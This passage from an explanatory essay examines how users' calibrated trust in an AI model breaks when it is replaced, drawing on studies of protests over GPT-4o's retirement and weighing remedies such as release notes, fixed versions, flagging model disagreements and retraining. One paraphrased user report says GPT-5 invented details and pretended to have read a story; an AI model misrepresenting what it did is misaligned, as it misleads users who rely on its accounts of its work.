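Wu's larger collection of 61,846 posts runs to March 2026 and also contains both kinds of complaint. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its responses, 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative, and 11% personalised support or a shared history of working together. Style and response quality share a category but need separating, because a user can miss a friendly tone even if the new answers are better. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, assigned the categories.

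Neither study can show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT users, because both relied on posts with the protesters' hashtag. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's from 6,270.

### A familiar manner and known behaviour

When a new model replaces an old one, users who were attached to the old model's manner miss how it talked to them, while those who relied on its known behaviour can no longer predict when the model will be right. Users may also complain simply because the new model does the job worse, even if its failures are easy to predict.

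Posts rarely make clear whether users are objecting to lower quality or to lost predictability. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who had found GPT-4o sharp at criticising fiction, while GPT-5 invented things and pretended to have read the story. The complaint is about quality, but it may also reflect lost predictability, because the user had learned to trust the old model with that task. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reports one comment that the old model had felt "like a friend of my heart" and another that the new one was uneven, sometimes beating its predecessor but falling behind competitors on other tasks. Uneven performance can make old trust unreliable, since the user would have to relearn what the model does well.

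An experiment could separate the effects of a model's manner from those of its behaviour. Researchers would let people work with one model for several weeks, then replace it. Half of them would get a model that kept the old tone but made different errors, and the other half would get one that made the same errors in a new tone. People who were attached to the manner should prefer the first replacement, while those who relied on known behaviour should do better work with the second, even if they liked it less.

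The distinction matters because a company can restore one without the other. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a version of ChatGPT with a personality more like what people had liked about GPT-4o, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). A familiar personality may comfort people who miss the old model, but it may also lead them to trust the new model wherever they trusted the old one, as pilots might with a familiar cockpit. Bansal's careful users lost money in much the same way, though nobody has shown that this happened with ChatGPT.

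Many of the protesters also objected to having no choice. Among the 31 posts that Lai classified as using the most coercive language, such as "forced", 52% also made claims about rights or fair treatment, compared with about 15% of the other posts. The group is small, and people who write about force are likely to write about rights too. Still, bringing back the old model would address this complaint as well as the others, which may be why users asked for it so often.

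### Do the remedies restore calibration?

Release notes are the easiest remedy, but nobody appears to have tested whether they help users recalibrate their trust after an update. Related evidence is not encouraging. A written description of MCAS did not prevent the second accident. Ventura and colleagues found that warning people about an AI's weakness made no significant difference to average trust among people who had seen the same examples. In one of the eWrite experiments, notices about updates that changed nothing made people more inclined to keep using the program.

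A bare notice that the model has changed could still help in principle, by prompting users to start counting successes and failures afresh. Suppose an operator using the Bayesian count from earlier has seen 200 successes and no failures, and so has a trust of 0.99. The new version is right in 90% of the cases the operator accepts. After 80 of these, with 8 failures, an operator who counts everything has a trust of 0.96. One who started again at the update has a trust of 0.88, which is much closer to the true rate of 0.90. But this works only if the operator sees the failures, and it doesn't show which cases have become worse.

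Fixed versions preserve calibration rather than restore it. A developer who keeps using a dated copy of a model can rely on what they have learned about it, as long as the other parts of the system stay the same. The copy also keeps its faults, and companies eventually withdraw it. Its main advantage is that people can compare it with the new version before they have to switch. GPT-4o users had no warning in 2025 and about two weeks to make this comparison in 2026.

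Notices about individual cases would be more useful than a general announcement. For a time after an update, a company could run both the old and new models and mark the cases where they disagree. If every question in the worked example has only two possible answers, the careful user would accept advice on the 72 familiar cases where the models agree and work alone on the other 28. With 95% accuracy when working alone, the user would get 98.6 right overall, almost the same as before the update. The company would have to run two models, and the user would have to do eight more cases by hand. This remedy is hypothetical. The nearest evidence comes from McGuirl and Sarter's study of a confidence display, which helped pilots decide when to trust an aid but did not involve an update.

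Retraining has somewhat better support. The workers who received an incompatible update to Marvin did worse at first, but their performance stabilised as they learned the new errors. They saw the result of every decision immediately, and each box had only a few features to learn. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a prediction was right, and so would learn much more slowly from ordinary practice. Employers could speed this up by having people practise on past cases with known outcomes, including some that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

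Pilots can't learn about rare failures through ordinary flying, which is the best argument for the simulator training that the FAA now requires for the MAX. Bahner's experiment suggests that seeing failures in training makes people check more, though still not enough. Because the FAA introduced the training together with a safer MCAS, we can't tell from the aircraft's later accident record how much the training improved pilots' expectations. A simulator test could measure this by comparing pilots who had practised handling a false sensor reading to pilots who had only read about one.
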